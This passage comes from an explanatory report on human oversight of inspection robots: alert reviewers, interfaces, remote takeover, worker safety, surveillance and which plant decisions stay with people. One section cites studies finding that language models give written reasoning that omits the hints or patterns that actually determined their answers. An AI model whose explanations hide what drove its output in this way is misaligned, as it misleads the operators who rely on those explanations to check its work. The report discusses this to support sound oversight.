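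It is hard to hide the software's verdict from someone reviewing an alert queue, because the software flagged every picture in it. The plant would have to mix in pictures that the software passed as normal. With one such picture for every alert, the fleet of twenty robots would need two reviewers on duty instead of one. It would take less reviewer time to do this only for the most serious hazards, or to tell the reviewer that there is an alert but not the type of hazard the software flagged.

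Planted alerts, which are test cases with known answers, work better for measuring reviewers than for improving them. *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* found that adding test cases to breast screening was no better than having two people screen each image. *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials*, published in January 2026, still describes people's tendency to miss rare targets as particularly stubborn. Planting about two hazards a day per robot would raise the share of alerts that show a hazard from 2.3% to 10%. Even at 10%, untrained searchers can miss 40% or more of targets, according to *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance*.

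The same paper describes seven remedies that Wolfe's group tried, including slower responses and a second searcher working on the same task. Only one helped people find more rare targets, which was to interrupt the normal work with short bursts in which targets were common and people received feedback. A plant could copy this by starting each shift with a ten-minute set of old pictures, half of them showing hazards. The bursts also raised the number of false alarms, so the plant should expect more false confirmations afterwards. Planted alerts also need a safeguard so that nobody sends a technician to a leak that doesn't exist.

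An undo button is a much cheaper way to reduce misses. Some people miss a rare target because they press "no" out of habit, then notice the mistake a moment later. *Influence of being videotaped on the prevalence effect during visual search* cites research in which letting people correct their last answer eliminated the extra misses that occur when targets are rare, though it made only a marginal difference when the search was difficult. An undo button would help if a reviewer saw a puddle and dismissed it too fast, but it would hardly help with a faint crack.

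In *Graded prioritisation of targets in search* (2023), larger rewards for rare targets also improved people's detection of them, but how often a target appeared affected detection more than its reward did. A bonus for each confirmed hazard might tempt reviewers to confirm too many alerts.

Rotation can mean changing the person or changing the task. According to *A connectionist model of complacency and adaptive recovery under automation*, experiments have established that returning control to the operator from time to time can prevent complacency. Once a week, for example, a person might judge every picture from one of an inspection robot's rounds without the software's help. At 20 seconds a picture, Roberta's 180 daily checks would take an hour.

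Swapping reviewers every hour or so is a sensible precaution against fatigue, but each swap adds a handover where an alert can get lost. Rotating people between the screen and the site is the most direct way to preserve field knowledge and also the most expensive, particularly at an unstaffed terminal.

Reviewers can easily be told whether the alerts they confirmed were real, because a technician goes to look, but dismissed alerts are rarely checked. Suppose the reviewer in the worked example wrongly dismisses 10% of real alerts and correctly dismisses 90% of false ones. About 1 in 380 dismissed alerts is then real, and a plant that investigated 20 of them a month would find a real one in only about 5% of months. Most feedback on wrong dismissals therefore has to come from planted cases.

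Planted cases can also measure each reviewer's error rate, but a precise estimate takes many of them. If a reviewer catches 45 of 50 planted hazards, the true catch rate could be from about 78% to 97%. The tests also need to include harmless cases, because a reviewer who knows that only misses count can get a perfect score by confirming everything. Staff may resent the tests, so it matters whether managers use the results to fix the queue or to discipline people.

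### Whether a reviewer adds anything

One objection to human confirmation is that a person who approves nearly everything adds only delay and someone to blame. Skitka's results partly support this. The aid was right on 88 of the 100 events, so a student who followed it blindly would have scored 88. Students who had the aid scored 88.67 on average, so their own judgement added less than one point. They handled 5.6 of its 12 mistakes correctly but made 5 mistakes of their own on events where it was right.

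The experiment by Dixon and colleagues shows that a reviewer's value depends heavily on how good the machine is. The percentages for students with an alarm follow from the paper's response rates:

| Alarm | Correct trials if the alarm decided alone | Correct trials by students with the alarm |
|---|---|---|
| Perfect | 100% | 95% |
| Prone to false alerts | 60% | 82% |
| Prone to misses | 60% | 89% |

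The students did much better than the two bad alarms alone and slightly worse than the perfect one alone. *Effects of Trust, Self-Confidence, and Feedback on the Use of Decision Automation*, from 2019, reports that a person and an alarm system together are often worse at telling real problems from false alarms than the system alone, because people rely on their own judgement more than they should. Robot software is far from perfect, so a good reviewer has plenty to correct.

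The sceptic is therefore right about some reviewers, but a high approval rate alone doesn't show which ones. If the software proposes the right response 99% of the time, a perfect reviewer approves 99% of its proposals. Overall accuracy doesn't show this either, because someone who dismissed every alert in the worked example without opening it would be right 97.7% of the time.

A fairer test compares the reviewer with the software acting alone. Suppose that without a reviewer, every alert would send out a technician:

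value of the reviewer = false alerts dismissed × cost of a visit − real alerts dismissed × cost of a missed hazard − alerts reviewed × cost of a review

With invented costs of $200 for a visit and $20 for a review, and the earlier $20,000 for a missed hazard, one robot gives these results:

| Reviewer | False alerts dismissed | Real alerts dismissed | Value a day |
|---|---|---|---|
| Careful | 90% | 10% | $2,690 |
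| Approves every alert | 0% | 0% | −$490 |
| Dismisses every alert | 100% | 100% | −$7,090 |

A reviewer who dismisses every alert does far more damage than one who wastes money by approving them all. A reviewer who correctly dismisses 90% of false alerts is worth having as long as they dismiss less than about a third of the real ones.

To fill in this table for a real person, a plant needs to insert test cases of both kinds among the alerts, record the outcome of each visit and log every decision. The log should record the software's verdict, the reviewer's verdict, the time between them and whether the reviewer opened the evidence. A reviewer who approves an alert after three seconds, when the picture takes twenty to examine, is probably not checking it. If a reviewer approves false test alerts as readily as real alerts, the plant should give them more time and better evidence or remove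 the approval step. Otherwise, the reviewer is answerable for mistakes they had little chance of catching.

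## Interfaces and the robot's behaviour around people

A reviewer who approves an alert after three seconds may be careless, but the screen may also offer nothing worth a longer look. If it shows only "Abnormal: pump 14" above two buttons, even an expert has to guess. To judge an alert, an operator needs at least the following:

| On the screen | What it lets the operator judge | What can happen without it |
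|---|---|---|
| The raw image or reading | Whether the software interpreted it correctly | The operator can only accept or reject a verdict |
| The location, on a map and by equipment name | What is nearby and who could get hurt | A technician goes to the wrong pump |
| The time of the reading | Whether it still describes the plant | An hour-old leak looks new |
| Earlier readings at the same point | Whether the change was sudden or gradual | An old, harmless stain leads to a visit |
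| The limit or question behind the alert | How abnormal the result is, and whether the rule made sense | A motor at 81 °C looks dangerous, although the limit is 80 °C |
| The condition of the sensor | Whether to trust the number | A drifting sensor sends people out every day |
| What the robot could not see | Which places the result doesn't cover | "No leak found" seems to include the back of the pump |
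| The possible responses and the time left | What to do next | The operator confirms a leak, then looks for a phone number |

Designers can easily forget to show what the robot could not see, because there is no picture of it. A drawing of the pump with the unseen side shaded grey would be enough.

According to Robotics 24/7, alerts appear on Orbit's home page, and users click through to the visual, thermal and acoustic analysis. Boston Dynamics says that with release 5.1 and the right equipment, one inspection can combine a sound recording, a thermal image and a short video of the same target in a single result. The operator then doesn't have to match up three files. But all three come from one visit and one position, so a pipe that blocks the camera may block the thermal image too.

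### Called in cold

*Situation awareness* is a person's grasp of what is going on around them. The engineer Mica Endsley's widely used 1995 definition has three levels: perceiving the relevant facts, understanding what they mean, and projecting what will happen next. When a carbon dioxide alert arrives, for example, an operator perceives that the reading has doubled, understands that a nearby pump has just started, and projects that the gas will reach a walkway before the next shift arrives.

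An operator who turns to an alert after an hour of other work can read the number immediately. Understanding it takes longer, because they don't know what the robot did before the alert or what else has changed in the plant. Predicting what will happen next is harder still. A technician who had been standing beside the pump would already know most of this.

A few lines at the top of the alert could give the operator much of the missing context: "Gas normal at 08:00 and 12:00, high at 16:00. Pump started at 15:40. Two contractors are working in the next bay. The robot is waiting five metres away." The software should take these facts from the plant's records and give the time of each. If a language model writes the summary and guesses why the gas is rising, the operator reads a theory before seeing any evidence.

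Plants can test situation awareness with a method Endsley developed for simulators. The trainer pauses an exercise without warning, blanks the screens and asks, for example, where each robot is, which alert is most urgent and what will happen in the next ten minutes. An operator who can answer only the first question is following the robots' movement but not their findings.

### How much the system should reveal

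In 2014, Jessie Chen and colleagues at the U.S. Army Research Laboratory turned Endsley's three levels into a model of what software should tell its user, called situation awareness-based agent transparency. For an overheating motor, the levels might look like this:

| Level | What the software reveals | Example |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | What it has found or proposes | Motor 6 is overheating |
| 2 | Why | It is 18 °C hotter than motor 5, which has the same load |
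| 3 | What it expects, and how sure it is | It may reach its shutdown temperature in three hours, but this rests on only two readings |

Mercado, Rupp, Chen and colleagues tested the model in *Intelligent Agent Transparency in Human-Agent Teaming for Multi-UxV Management* (2016). Participants managed a team of unmanned vehicles in a simulation, and software recommended a first and a second plan for each mission. The first plan was wrong in three of every eight missions because the software lacked information that the participants had. Participants performed better when the software revealed more, without a heavier workload or slower responses. They also trusted the software more, but it was wrong just as often however much it revealed, so the extra trust is not a benefit in itself.

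Giving people more information can also make their performance worse. In *The Effect of Agent Reasoning Transparency on Automation Bias* (2016), Wright, Chen and colleagues had people guide a simulated convoy with software whose suggested route changes were right about two-thirds of the time. People accepted fewer wrong suggestions when they could see the software's reasons, but when it gave still more detail, they performed worse and automation bias increased.

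Later experiments outside the military give more reason for caution. Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Goldstein and colleagues (2021), in *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability*, asked people to estimate flat prices with help from a statistical model. People who could see how a simple model worked were better at predicting its output but worse at noticing its large mistakes, apparently because they had too much to take in. In *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?* (2021), Bansal, Wu and colleagues found that explanations made people more likely to accept an AI system's recommendation, whether or not it was correct.

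These results are easier to reconcile if extra information helps only when the operator can use it to check the answer. An operator can look up the temperature of the identical motor next door, but can't check the answer with a list of forty factors that the model used. None of these experiments involved inspection robots, so a plant should test its own screens on old alerts with known causes, including some that the software got wrong.

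The screen should show the quality of the observation separately from the probability of a hazard. A "5% chance of a leak" could come from a clear picture that almost certainly shows a shadow, or from one so blurred that the software has little evidence either way. The operator can dismiss the alert in the first case but needs another picture in the second.

### Explanations written by the model

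In April 2026, Boston Dynamics added what it calls transparent reasoning to Orbit's AI inspections. Users can now read, beside each answer, how the model interpreted their question and the steps it took to reach its conclusion.

The model's explanation is most useful for finding badly chosen questions. Suppose plant staff ask whether the door is closed, and the model answers "yes" because the roller door on the left is down. If they meant the fire door on the right, they can see the mistake in the explanation and rewrite the question. An explanation can also show that the model read the wrong scale on a gauge or mistook a reflection for the oil level in a sight glass. An answer of "yes" or "70%" alone would not show any of these errors.

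Boston Dynamics goes too far when it promises that users can see "exactly" how the model reached its answer. A model's written reasoning is more output from the same model, and it can leave out what determined the answer. In *Language Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2023), Turpin, Michael and colleagues gave language models example questions in which the correct option was always "A". The models then tended to choose A on new questions and wrote plausible explanations that didn't mention the pattern.

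Models trained to reason at length have the same weakness. In *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025), researchers at the AI company Anthropic added hints to questions. When the hint changed the answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned it about 25% of the time and DeepSeek R1 about 39%. These were text questions, and the models are older than the Gemini models in Orbit, so the percentages don't carry over to photographs of gauges. But a buyer has no better figure, because Boston Dynamics' announcement gives no accuracy rates for the explanations or the answers.

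Even an honest explanation may say little about whether the reading is right. By Bayes' rule, it is evidence only if the model writes convincing explanations more often for real hazards than for false alerts. Take the earlier worked example, in which 2.3% of alerts were real, and suppose that reviewers find the explanation convincing for 95% of real alerts and 90% of false ones (invented figures):

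odds after reading the explanation = odds before × (95% ÷ 90%)

A convincing explanation raises the probability that an alert is real from 2.3% to about 2.4%, so an operator who feels much surer after reading one is probably mistaken.

The screen should therefore hide the text until the operator has judged the picture. It also helps if the explanation points to something visible, such as by marking where the model placed the needle and the ends of the scale. The operator can then see in a second or two whether the mark is on the needle.

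### One operator and a mixed fleet

An operator with several robots also needs to see how their findings fit together. *Lessons learned* (Mitchell, Baniqued and colleagues, 2023) describes a trial of a "Symbiotic Multi-Robot Fleet", in which the robots help one another, at RAICo1, a mock-up of a nuclear site in Cumbria, north-west England. An operator coordinated four ground robots, a small drone and a fixed robot arm through a digital twin of the building. The twin also displayed the robots and their findings.

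The mission was to find and examine a leak beside a waste drum:

1. Two wheeled robots mapped the rooms with laser scanners, so that the operator could compare the result with the building plans.
2. The drone sent back live video of a puddle beside the drum. A caution tag then marked the place in the digital twin.
3. The operator sent CARMA, a wheeled robot with radar and radiation sensors, to find out whether the puddle was contaminated.
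4. Spot collected a gamma-radiation sensor from the fixed arm. The operator then drove Spot to the spill by remote control, where it took readings at 5.5 cm intervals up to a height of about 1.2 metres.

The sequence is a good model for confirming a hazard, because each finding determined which robot the operator sent next. The radar also did what a camera can't, distinguishing a dry floor from plain water, and both from a solution of bath salts that stood in for radioactive liquid.

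The trial is much weaker evidence about operators. Mitchell and colleagues say that the hazard tags minimised cognitive overload, but they report no workload measurements or comparison with another interface. They also acknowledge that their operator had less data to handle than operators in the DARPA Subterranean Challenge, an American competition in which one person supervised a team of robots searching tunnels and other underground spaces. Some of those operators received 13 detections a minute.

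Mitchell and colleagues wanted the digital twin to receive data in almost real time, but because of wireless problems, the data for analysis reached it only after the mission. The gamma readings were simulated for safety reasons. The twin displayed them as a stack of coloured discs, small and pale blue for the lowest level and dark red for the highest.

That display shows how a digital twin can mislead. The disc for the highest radiation level is six times as wide as the one for the lowest, so it covers 36 times the area, and without numbers an operator can't tell how much the radiation differs. A disc drawn from an hour-old or simulated reading also looks the same as one drawn from a fresh measurement. Every object in a digital twin should show when its data arrived and whether a sensor measured it.

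### Taking over by remote control

An operator may want to take over when a robot is stuck, when it asks for help or when a doubtful reading needs a closer look. Mitchell and colleagues report that the nuclear industry currently prefers remote control to full autonomy for simple inspections, because a person can step in as soon as something fails. Taking over helps only if the operator can drive better than the robot in that situation, and results from the underground competition give reasons to doubt this. Mitchell and colleagues report that one team found autonomous navigation more reliable than remote driving on difficult ground. Another team abandoned most of its stuck robots because the operator was too busy, and the operator could not free them by joystick.

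Delay makes driving much harder. While the picture travels to the operator and the command travels back, the robot keeps moving:

distance moved before a command takes effect = speed × total delay

Boston Dynamics' *Spot Instructions for Use* (2023) lists three maximum speeds for manual driving, which give these distances:

| Total delay | Slow (0.5 m/s) | Medium (0.9 m/s) | Fast (1.6 m/s) |
|---|---|---|---|
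| 0.2 seconds | 0.1 m | 0.2 m | 0.3 m |
| 1 second | 0.5 m | 0.9 m | 1.6 m |
| 10 seconds | 5 m | 9 m | 16 m |

The longest delay is plausible, since one team in the competition drove its robots with a 10-second lag. Experiments since the 1960s have found that people facing long delays adopt a "move and wait" strategy: they make a small movement, then wait to see the result before making the next. A 20-metre drive at 0.5 m/s takes 40 seconds without delay, but 4 minutes if the operator moves the robot one metre at a time and waits 10 seconds after each step. It is usually better for the operator to choose a place on the map and let the robot find its own way there, because the operator then doesn't have to wait after each step.

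An operator relying on a camera is also much less aware of the surroundings than someone standing there, and may not notice a hose behind the robot or a person coming round a corner. Boston Dynamics warns that Spot's camera images may appear to overlap even though its obstacle-avoidance system has gaps in its view, especially at the rear corners. An operator can therefore see a bucket on the screen and wrongly assume that the robot will avoid it.

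Stairs are a particularly bad place for an operator to take over from the robot. Boston Dynamics advises operators not to suspend or abruptly change commands while Spot is climbing, because stopping on stairs makes it less stable. If Spot's software has to stop the robot there, it tries to get it off the staircase first. If Spot loses the signal from its controller, it sits down after 3 seconds and switches off its motors after 8, unless someone has enabled a feature such as AutoReturn.

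Handing control back to the software needs as much care as taking it. The screen should always show whether a person or the software is in control, and the person should have to end the takeover deliberately. Before the mission resumes, the software should confirm the robot's position and list the checks it missed. In the underground competition, one robot freed another by bumping into it but lost track of its own position. An operator who saw only that the stuck robot was moving again could have resumed both missions and lost the one that had freed it.

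### What workers can see and hear

People on site have no alert screen, so they have to work out what a robot is doing from its lights, sounds and movement. Spot has lights, a buzzer and a speaker for this purpose, but accounts of the signals differ:

| Source | Signal | Meaning |
|---|---|---|
| Sphere Drones, a reseller | Blinking green | Normal operation |
| Sphere Drones | Flashing white | An inspection is under way |
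| Automated Warehouse's *Boston Dynamics’ Spot expands sensing, software features* | Flashing red | Moving through specific areas |
| Boston Dynamics, in a photo caption | Amber | Caution, as Spot walks up stairs |

The robot may well use all of these. Boston Dynamics' *Audio Visual Service* also lets developers define their own patterns and change the colours, brightness and volume. Custom signals are useful at a plant where red already means fire, but a contractor who learned the signals at one site may misread them at the next. A company with several sites should choose one set of signals, teach it during safety induction and print it on the robot.

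The signals give little warning at close range. According to iFixit's *Boston Dynamics Spot*, the robot can project light up to 1.8 metres in front of itself. At 1.6 m/s, Spot covers that distance in 1.1 seconds, so someone stepping out from behind a tank would have almost no time to react. At 0.5 m/s, they would have 3.6 seconds. The buzzer reaches 110 decibels at one metre at its loudest setting. Sound in the open drops by about 6 decibels each time the distance doubles, so at 8 metres the buzzer would be about 92 decibels, and a person wearing ear protection beside a compressor might not hear it.

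Workers also shouldn't assume that the robot has detected them because its lights are on. Boston Dynamics warns that Spot may fail to detect moving obstacles and can collide with people even when obstacle detection is working. By default, Spot tries to stay only about 7.5 cm from obstacles. According to Automated Warehouse, it needs an extra sensor package to detect moving people and forklifts, give a signal and keep a greater distance.

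### How a worker can stop the robot

Beilstein reports for Manufacturing.net that a redesign of Spot added a physical emergency stop button to the robot's back, alongside the stop controls on the tablet and in the fleet software. DroneDeploy's *E-Stop* explains that pressing the button cuts power to the motors. The software version also lets the motors run only if the robot stays in regular contact with chosen devices.

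The button on Spot's back is in an awkward place for a worker in trouble. Boston Dynamics' older *Spot User Guide* tells people to stay at least 2 metres from the robot while it is operating, which is too far away to press the button. Someone who reaches for it from behind also comes close to the robot's blind spots. The button is useful if Spot has pinned someone against a wall, but it is a poor way to make the robot wait.

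Cutting the power can also create a hazard. Spot, which weighs about 33 kg, lowers its body and stops within one metre on flat ground, but it may tip over on a slope or stairs. Boston Dynamics therefore says to use the emergency stop only in an emergency that people can't resolve another way, and only with a full view of the robot and its surroundings. A remote operator looking through the robot's cameras rarely has that view, so an ordinary command to stop or sit is usually the better choice for them.

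For less urgent cases, release 5.1 introduced printed markers that workers, including cleaners, can put in the robot's path without using any software. In a webinar, Boston Dynamics product managers explain that one kind makes Spot look for another route, for instance around a maintenance job, and another makes it sit down and power off, for instance during an emergency. The company's written announcement also mentions a marker that sends Spot back to its dock.

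Spot has to detect a marker before it can respond to it, so a marker can't replace a stop button when the robot is already too close. If a contractor leaves a marker behind on Friday, the robot may also avoid that area for days. Whenever a marker changes a mission, the robot should therefore send the operator an alert with the marker's location and a list of the skipped checks.

None of these controls lets a worker ask why the robot is there or report something it has missed. A label with the robot's number and a phone number would be enough at first. A better option would be a button that calls the control room and adds the robot's location and latest pictures to the alert queue. As the fight in Huntington Park showed, the button must also indicate immediately whether anyone has received the call.

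The site has to arrange much of this, because the manufacturer can't foresee every use. Boston Dynamics requires a risk assessment for each application and expects whoever sets up the robot to write instructions for that application. Its manual defines a bystander as anyone likely to be near Spot who is not a trained, authorised operator, which at most plants means nearly everybody. The instructions need to reach those people too, including cleaners, visitors and contractors on the night shift.

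### When a patrol meets a person

Spot's security patrols arrived in the 5.1 release on 20 January 2026, according to The Robot Report's *Boston Dynamics releases Spot and Orbit 5.1 with new Spot Cam* (2026). They are unusual because the robot deliberately responds to people. It stops, lights up, takes pictures, alerts the operator and walks on. The product managers say the aim is to find people who are not expected on site at that hour.

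Most of this sequence makes sense. Pausing makes the robot less likely to collide with the person, the lights make it obvious that something has happened, and the panorama may show whether anyone else is there. The robot also doesn't try to question or detain anyone, which would be dangerous if the person were an intruder and would insult a cleaner.

Resuming the route is harder to defend. If the operator opens the alert two minutes later, a robot walking at 0.9 m/s may be more than 100 metres away. Little is lost if the person was an intruder, who has probably left by then. But if the person is an electrician who has collapsed beside a switchboard, the robot has left the only place where its cameras and speaker could help, and the electrician may believe that someone is already on the way.

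A safer rule would be for the robot to wait at a distance until an operator has looked at the pictures, at least when the person is lying down or not moving. If no operator answers within a few minutes, the alert should escalate like any other urgent alert. This would interrupt the patrol, and the robot would have to stay clear of escape routes. The operator's screen should offer "call an ambulance" and "speak to this person" as well as "intruder" and "authorised", because an operator given only the last two choices could easily misjudge an injured worker.

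The alert also doesn't show whether someone is allowed to be there, so the operator needs the night's work permits and staff list next to the picture. Without them, the same cleaner will probably trigger a false alert every night until operators stop looking.

### Being watched

A camera that checks pumps also records the people beside them. In the Boston Dynamics webinar, a customer says it is comforting to know that, when the maintenance crew is short-staffed, there is "somebody out there looking to keep an eye on things". The crew may be less comfortable with the camera than their manager is.

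Surveys suggest that many people would object to being tracked at work. *AI in Hiring and Evaluating Workers* (2023), a Pew Research Center survey of about 11,000 American adults, found that 61% opposed employers using AI to track workers' movements, and 81% thought that such uses would make workers feel inappropriately watched. The survey didn't cover inspection robots, and people may feel differently about a machine that mostly photographs gauges.

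Research on workplace monitoring partly supports these worries. In *A Meta-Analysis of the Effects of Electronic Performance Monitoring on Work Outcomes* (2022), Ravid, White and colleagues combined 94 samples covering more than 23,000 workers. They found that monitoring slightly increased stress, and found no evidence that it improved performance. Workers had better attitudes when employers were open about the monitoring and made it less invasive. The studies covered ordinary electronic monitoring, and a patrol robot that photographs employees and reports them to security is probably more intrusive than most of it.

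Workers also have reason to ask where the pictures go. Customers who use AIVI-Learning, Orbit's newer set of AI models, must share data with Boston Dynamics, which uses it to train and improve the models. The company says the data is shared only with Boston Dynamics, although the service now runs on Google's Gemini models. The company doesn't explain in its announcement how it treats pictures with people in them. Customers should find out before the first round whether Google processes the images and whether faces are blurred.

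These concerns also affect safety. Workers who think the robot reports on them may avoid it, obstruct it or keep quiet about a hazard it missed, and the plant then loses some of its best information. Blurring people in equipment photographs, deleting unneeded pictures and keeping patrol images separate from maintenance records would help. So would a written promise not to use inspection pictures to measure breaks or punish small lapses. If a manager breaks that promise even once, for example by using a photograph of a leaking valve to discipline the technician standing next to it, workers will have good reason to keep away from the robot.

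## Which decisions stay with people

A picture of a leaking valve can lead to a repair order, a shutdown or a reprimand for the technician standing beside it. Few people would want software to issue the reprimand, but it could reasonably open the repair order, and some shutdowns have to happen before anyone has seen a picture. A plant can settle most of these cases in advance by asking four questions about each action:

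1. How fast must the action come?
2. Can someone undo it?
3. What does it cost if it is wrong?
4. Does the decision need knowledge that the system lacks?

The questions apply to actions, not to robots or alerts, because one gas reading may prompt several actions with different answers.

| Action | Time available | Can someone undo it? | Cost if wrong | Knowledge the system may lack | Who decides |
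|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Repeat a reading | Minutes | Yes | A few minutes of robot time | Very little | Software |
| Open a work order | Hours or days | Yes | A planner's time | Whether a repair is already planned | Software opens it; a planner sets the priority |
| Sound an evacuation alarm | Seconds or minutes | Partly | Lost work, and less trust in the next alarm | Which escape route is safe | Fixed detectors that agree, or a person |
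| Shut down a unit | Seconds, or hours for a precaution | Partly | Lost production and a risky restart | What the rest of the plant is doing | A safety instrumented system if seconds count; otherwise a person |
| Send a person into a suspect area | Rarely urgent, except for a rescue | No | A life | What else is in the air, and which equipment is isolated | A person |
| Restart after an alert | Almost never urgent | No | Possibly far more than the original fault | Why the unit stopped, and whether anyone is inside it | A person |

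A single alert from a robot is too little evidence to justify evacuating a plant. If every alert triggered the evacuation alarm, the robot in the worked example would sound it about 25 times a day. An operator should therefore get a few minutes to judge such an alert before any default action starts.

Even in an urgent rescue, a person should decide whether to send people in, not software. The gas that knocked out one technician can easily overcome a colleague who runs in to help. A robot can go first, and anyone asked to follow should know what it measured and be free to refuse.

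Stopping and restarting need different rules. A needless stop loses production, whereas the two restarts at Marshall released 81% of the oil spilled there. Software can safely be allowed to block a restart, but only a person should be able to order one.

People should also decide whether to override a protection or keep using equipment with a known defect. Someone may need to disable a gas detector for an hour while a welder works nearby, or run a noisy motor until the spare part arrives. Both decisions put other people at risk to keep work going, so each needs a named owner, an end date and extra precautions until then. Software can enforce the end date, but it should not accept the defect by default, for example by hiding repeated alerts about a known fault.

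### What a person's approval is worth

When the four questions point in different directions, a plant can estimate what approval is worth. The earlier formula for a reviewer's value left out the harm done while the reviewer decides. With that included and the small cost of the review itself ignored, approval is worth having if:

(1 − p) × r × C(wrong) > p × ((1 − m) × L(delay) + m × L(miss))

Here *p* is the probability that the hazard is real, *r* is the share of needless actions the reviewer prevents, and *m* is the share of real hazards they dismiss. C(wrong) is the loss from a needless action, L(delay) is the loss while the reviewer decides, and L(miss) is the loss from dismissing a real hazard. Urgency raises L(delay), an irreversible action has a high C(wrong), and *r* is higher when the reviewer has information the system lacks.

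Suppose a needless compressor stop costs $10,000, and the reviewer prevents 90% of needless stops but dismisses 10% of real hazards. With invented losses, the two sides of the formula are:

| Evidence and hazard | *p* | L(delay) | L(miss) | Approval saves | Approval costs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One robot alert, slow leak | 2.3% | $10,000 | $1 million | $8,800 | $2,500 |
| One robot alert, fast leak | 2.3% | $1 million | $2 million | $8,800 | $25,300 |
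| Two independent detections, slow leak | 53% | $10,000 | $1 million | $4,200 | $57,800 |

Human approval is worth requiring when the evidence is weak and there is time to think. After two independent detections, a reviewer has fewer needless stops to prevent and many more real hazards to delay or dismiss. Even if the reviewer dismissed only 1% of real hazards, requiring approval would cost about $10,500 per decision and save $4,200.

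The formula is unsuitable for deciding whether to send someone into a gas cloud, because a plant shouldn't weigh a life against an hour of production. Its results are also only as accurate as the estimates of *r* and *m*, and plants rarely measure either.

### Shutting down without asking anyone

A safety instrumented system is a separate set of sensors, logic and valves that automatically brings a plant to a safe state. For example, if the pressure in a vessel passes its limit, the sensors signal a logic unit, which closes the feed valve within seconds. Nobody approves the closure at the time, because engineers made that decision years earlier, when they could work through the consequences calmly.

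The international standard for these systems in process plants, IEC 61511, grades each safety function by how often it fails when needed. A function at level 1, the lowest, must fail less than once in every 10 times it is needed. The limit is ten times lower at each higher level, reaching 1 in 10,000 at level 4.

A patrol robot with a human reviewer doesn't reach level 1. The robot in the worked example detects 95% of the hazards in front of it, and a careful reviewer confirms 90% of the real alerts. Together they catch 85.5% of hazards and miss 14.5%, even if the robot is always in the right place. A robot on six-hour rounds would also miss almost every leak that lasts only ten minutes.

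A much better detector would still leave the problem of proof. Plants test safety functions at set intervals to find hidden faults, and a standard approximation gives the share of time that a function is out of action:

share of time out of action = hidden faults per year × years between tests ÷ 2

If the function develops one hidden fault every 50 years and is tested every year, it is unavailable 1% of the time. Nobody can do this calculation for a vision-language model that its vendor replaces between tests. The robot's alert also depends on a battery, a wireless network and a person at a desk, any of which may fail during the emergency.

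A robot's warning can lead an operator to stop a unit before the automatic system has to, but the plant shouldn't count that warning as a safety function when it calculates how much protection it has.

Voting between detectors reduces false trips without involving a person. After a trip, the system normally holds the plant in its safe state until someone resets it, so the restart remains a human decision.

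### Robots that turn valves and fight fires

Robots that can act on what they find will test this division. ADNOC, Abu Dhabi's national oil company, already has a Taurob inspection robot at its Taweelah gas compression plant. With Equinor, Petrobras, TotalEnergies and other partners, it is developing a heavier robot that can lift equipment and turn valves. Zawya reports that the new robot will work either by remote control or autonomously and is due to be operational by the end of 2026. As of early October, there seem to be no reports that it has started work.

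ADNOC's announcement gives no list of valve movements that a person must approve, and a single rule for all valves would be a mistake. Closing the valves at both ends of a full pipe traps liquid, which expands as it warms and can burst the pipe. Opening a valve that a technician has shut for maintenance could kill someone working downstream. The robot's camera shows the handle but not what is in the pipe or who is relying on the valve to stay shut. The operator should therefore approve each movement, and the screen should show the valve's number, its position and any open work permits.

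The robot would also be too slow for emergency protection. If it walked 200 metres at 1 metre per second, it would need more than three minutes just to reach the valve. Its main benefit is keeping technicians out of dangerous areas, which it does even if a person approves every turn of the handle.

Nguyen Canh, Tran Viet and colleagues (2026), in *SafeGuard ASF*, propose giving robots more authority. They work for Strike Robotics, and they want humanoid robots to guard "dark factories", which run with nobody on site. The software sorts a fire into four stages:

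| Stage of fire | Response |
|---|---|
| 1, heat only; 2, visible flame | Alert the control centre, request that the power be cut and prepare the suppression system |
| 3, fully developed; 4, dying down | Retreat, start suppression immediately and notify the emergency services |

If the robot finds an intruder, it challenges them verbally and leaves the decision to intervene to human security staff.

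It makes sense for the robot to act without approval on a large fire, because there is little doubt left for a person to resolve. But suppression is most effective while a fire is small. If nobody at the control centre answers during stage 2, the robot does not start suppression until the fire has grown.

The software's measure of severity is also doubtful. The fire score is the share of the camera's picture that the fire fills, multiplied by the detector's confidence. The same fire fills about a quarter as much of the picture from twice the distance, so a robot that stays farther away will give it a lower score. The stage also depends on smoke, growth and duration, which should reduce the error but may not remove it.

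A false alarm could also do serious harm. Some suppression systems release carbon dioxide, which can suffocate anyone in the room, and maintenance technicians visit even dark factories. The system would need to detect anyone inside before discharging the gas.

The evidence comes mostly from simulation. On a real robot, the team demonstrated walking, avoiding obstacles, detecting people and shaking hands, but not firefighting. They report success rates of 92% for fire and 88% for each of two other hazards, with 20 trials per hazard. Those rates are impossible, because 20 trials can only produce multiples of 5%.

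In another scenario, a pipe is 61 °C hotter than normal, and the software traces the heat to a control valve stuck at 15% open instead of 65%. The valve is reset remotely two minutes after detection, but Nguyen Canh and colleagues don't explain who ordered the reset. If a technician had throttled the valve by hand because of a leak downstream, reopening it would have worsened the leak, and a thermal image of the pipe would not have shown why the valve was throttled.

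Conventional sprinklers already act without anyone's approval, so a factory can have automatic fire protection without letting the robot do the same. The team lists human override, safety certification and redundant robots among the things industrial deployment still requires.

### The case for wider autonomy

People are often slow, absent or in danger, so rules that reserve decisions for them can make accidents worse. In the earlier gas example, more than seven minutes could pass before anything happened, and at Marshall, people convinced themselves that a correct leak alarm was false.

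Each of these problems has a narrower remedy than giving the robot general authority. When people are too slow, the plant needs automatic protection that moves it towards a safe state. When they are absent, it needs a good default action and equipment that can stay stopped until someone arrives. When they would be in danger, the robot can go in their place and still follow their instructions. These problems don't justify letting software restart equipment, because the only loss from waiting for a person while it is stopped is usually production. At Marshall, software trained on the line's earlier false alarms might well have made the same wrong diagnosis and restarted the pumps sooner.

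The reply is weaker for actions where delay and error are both expensive and reviewers are bad at catching mistakes. A plant could then let the software do more without confirmation, adding one type of action at a time based on its record. If operators check 300 proposed actions and find no mistakes, the true error rate is probably below 1%. That is enough evidence to let the software repeat a reading on its own, where a mistake costs $10. But if a mistake costs $1 million, a 1% error rate means an expected loss of $10,000 per action.

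The 300 cases must be ones where someone later established the correct answer, because an operator who approves everything would give bad software a perfect record. The count should also restart when the vendor changes the model.

### Human oversight under the EU AI Act

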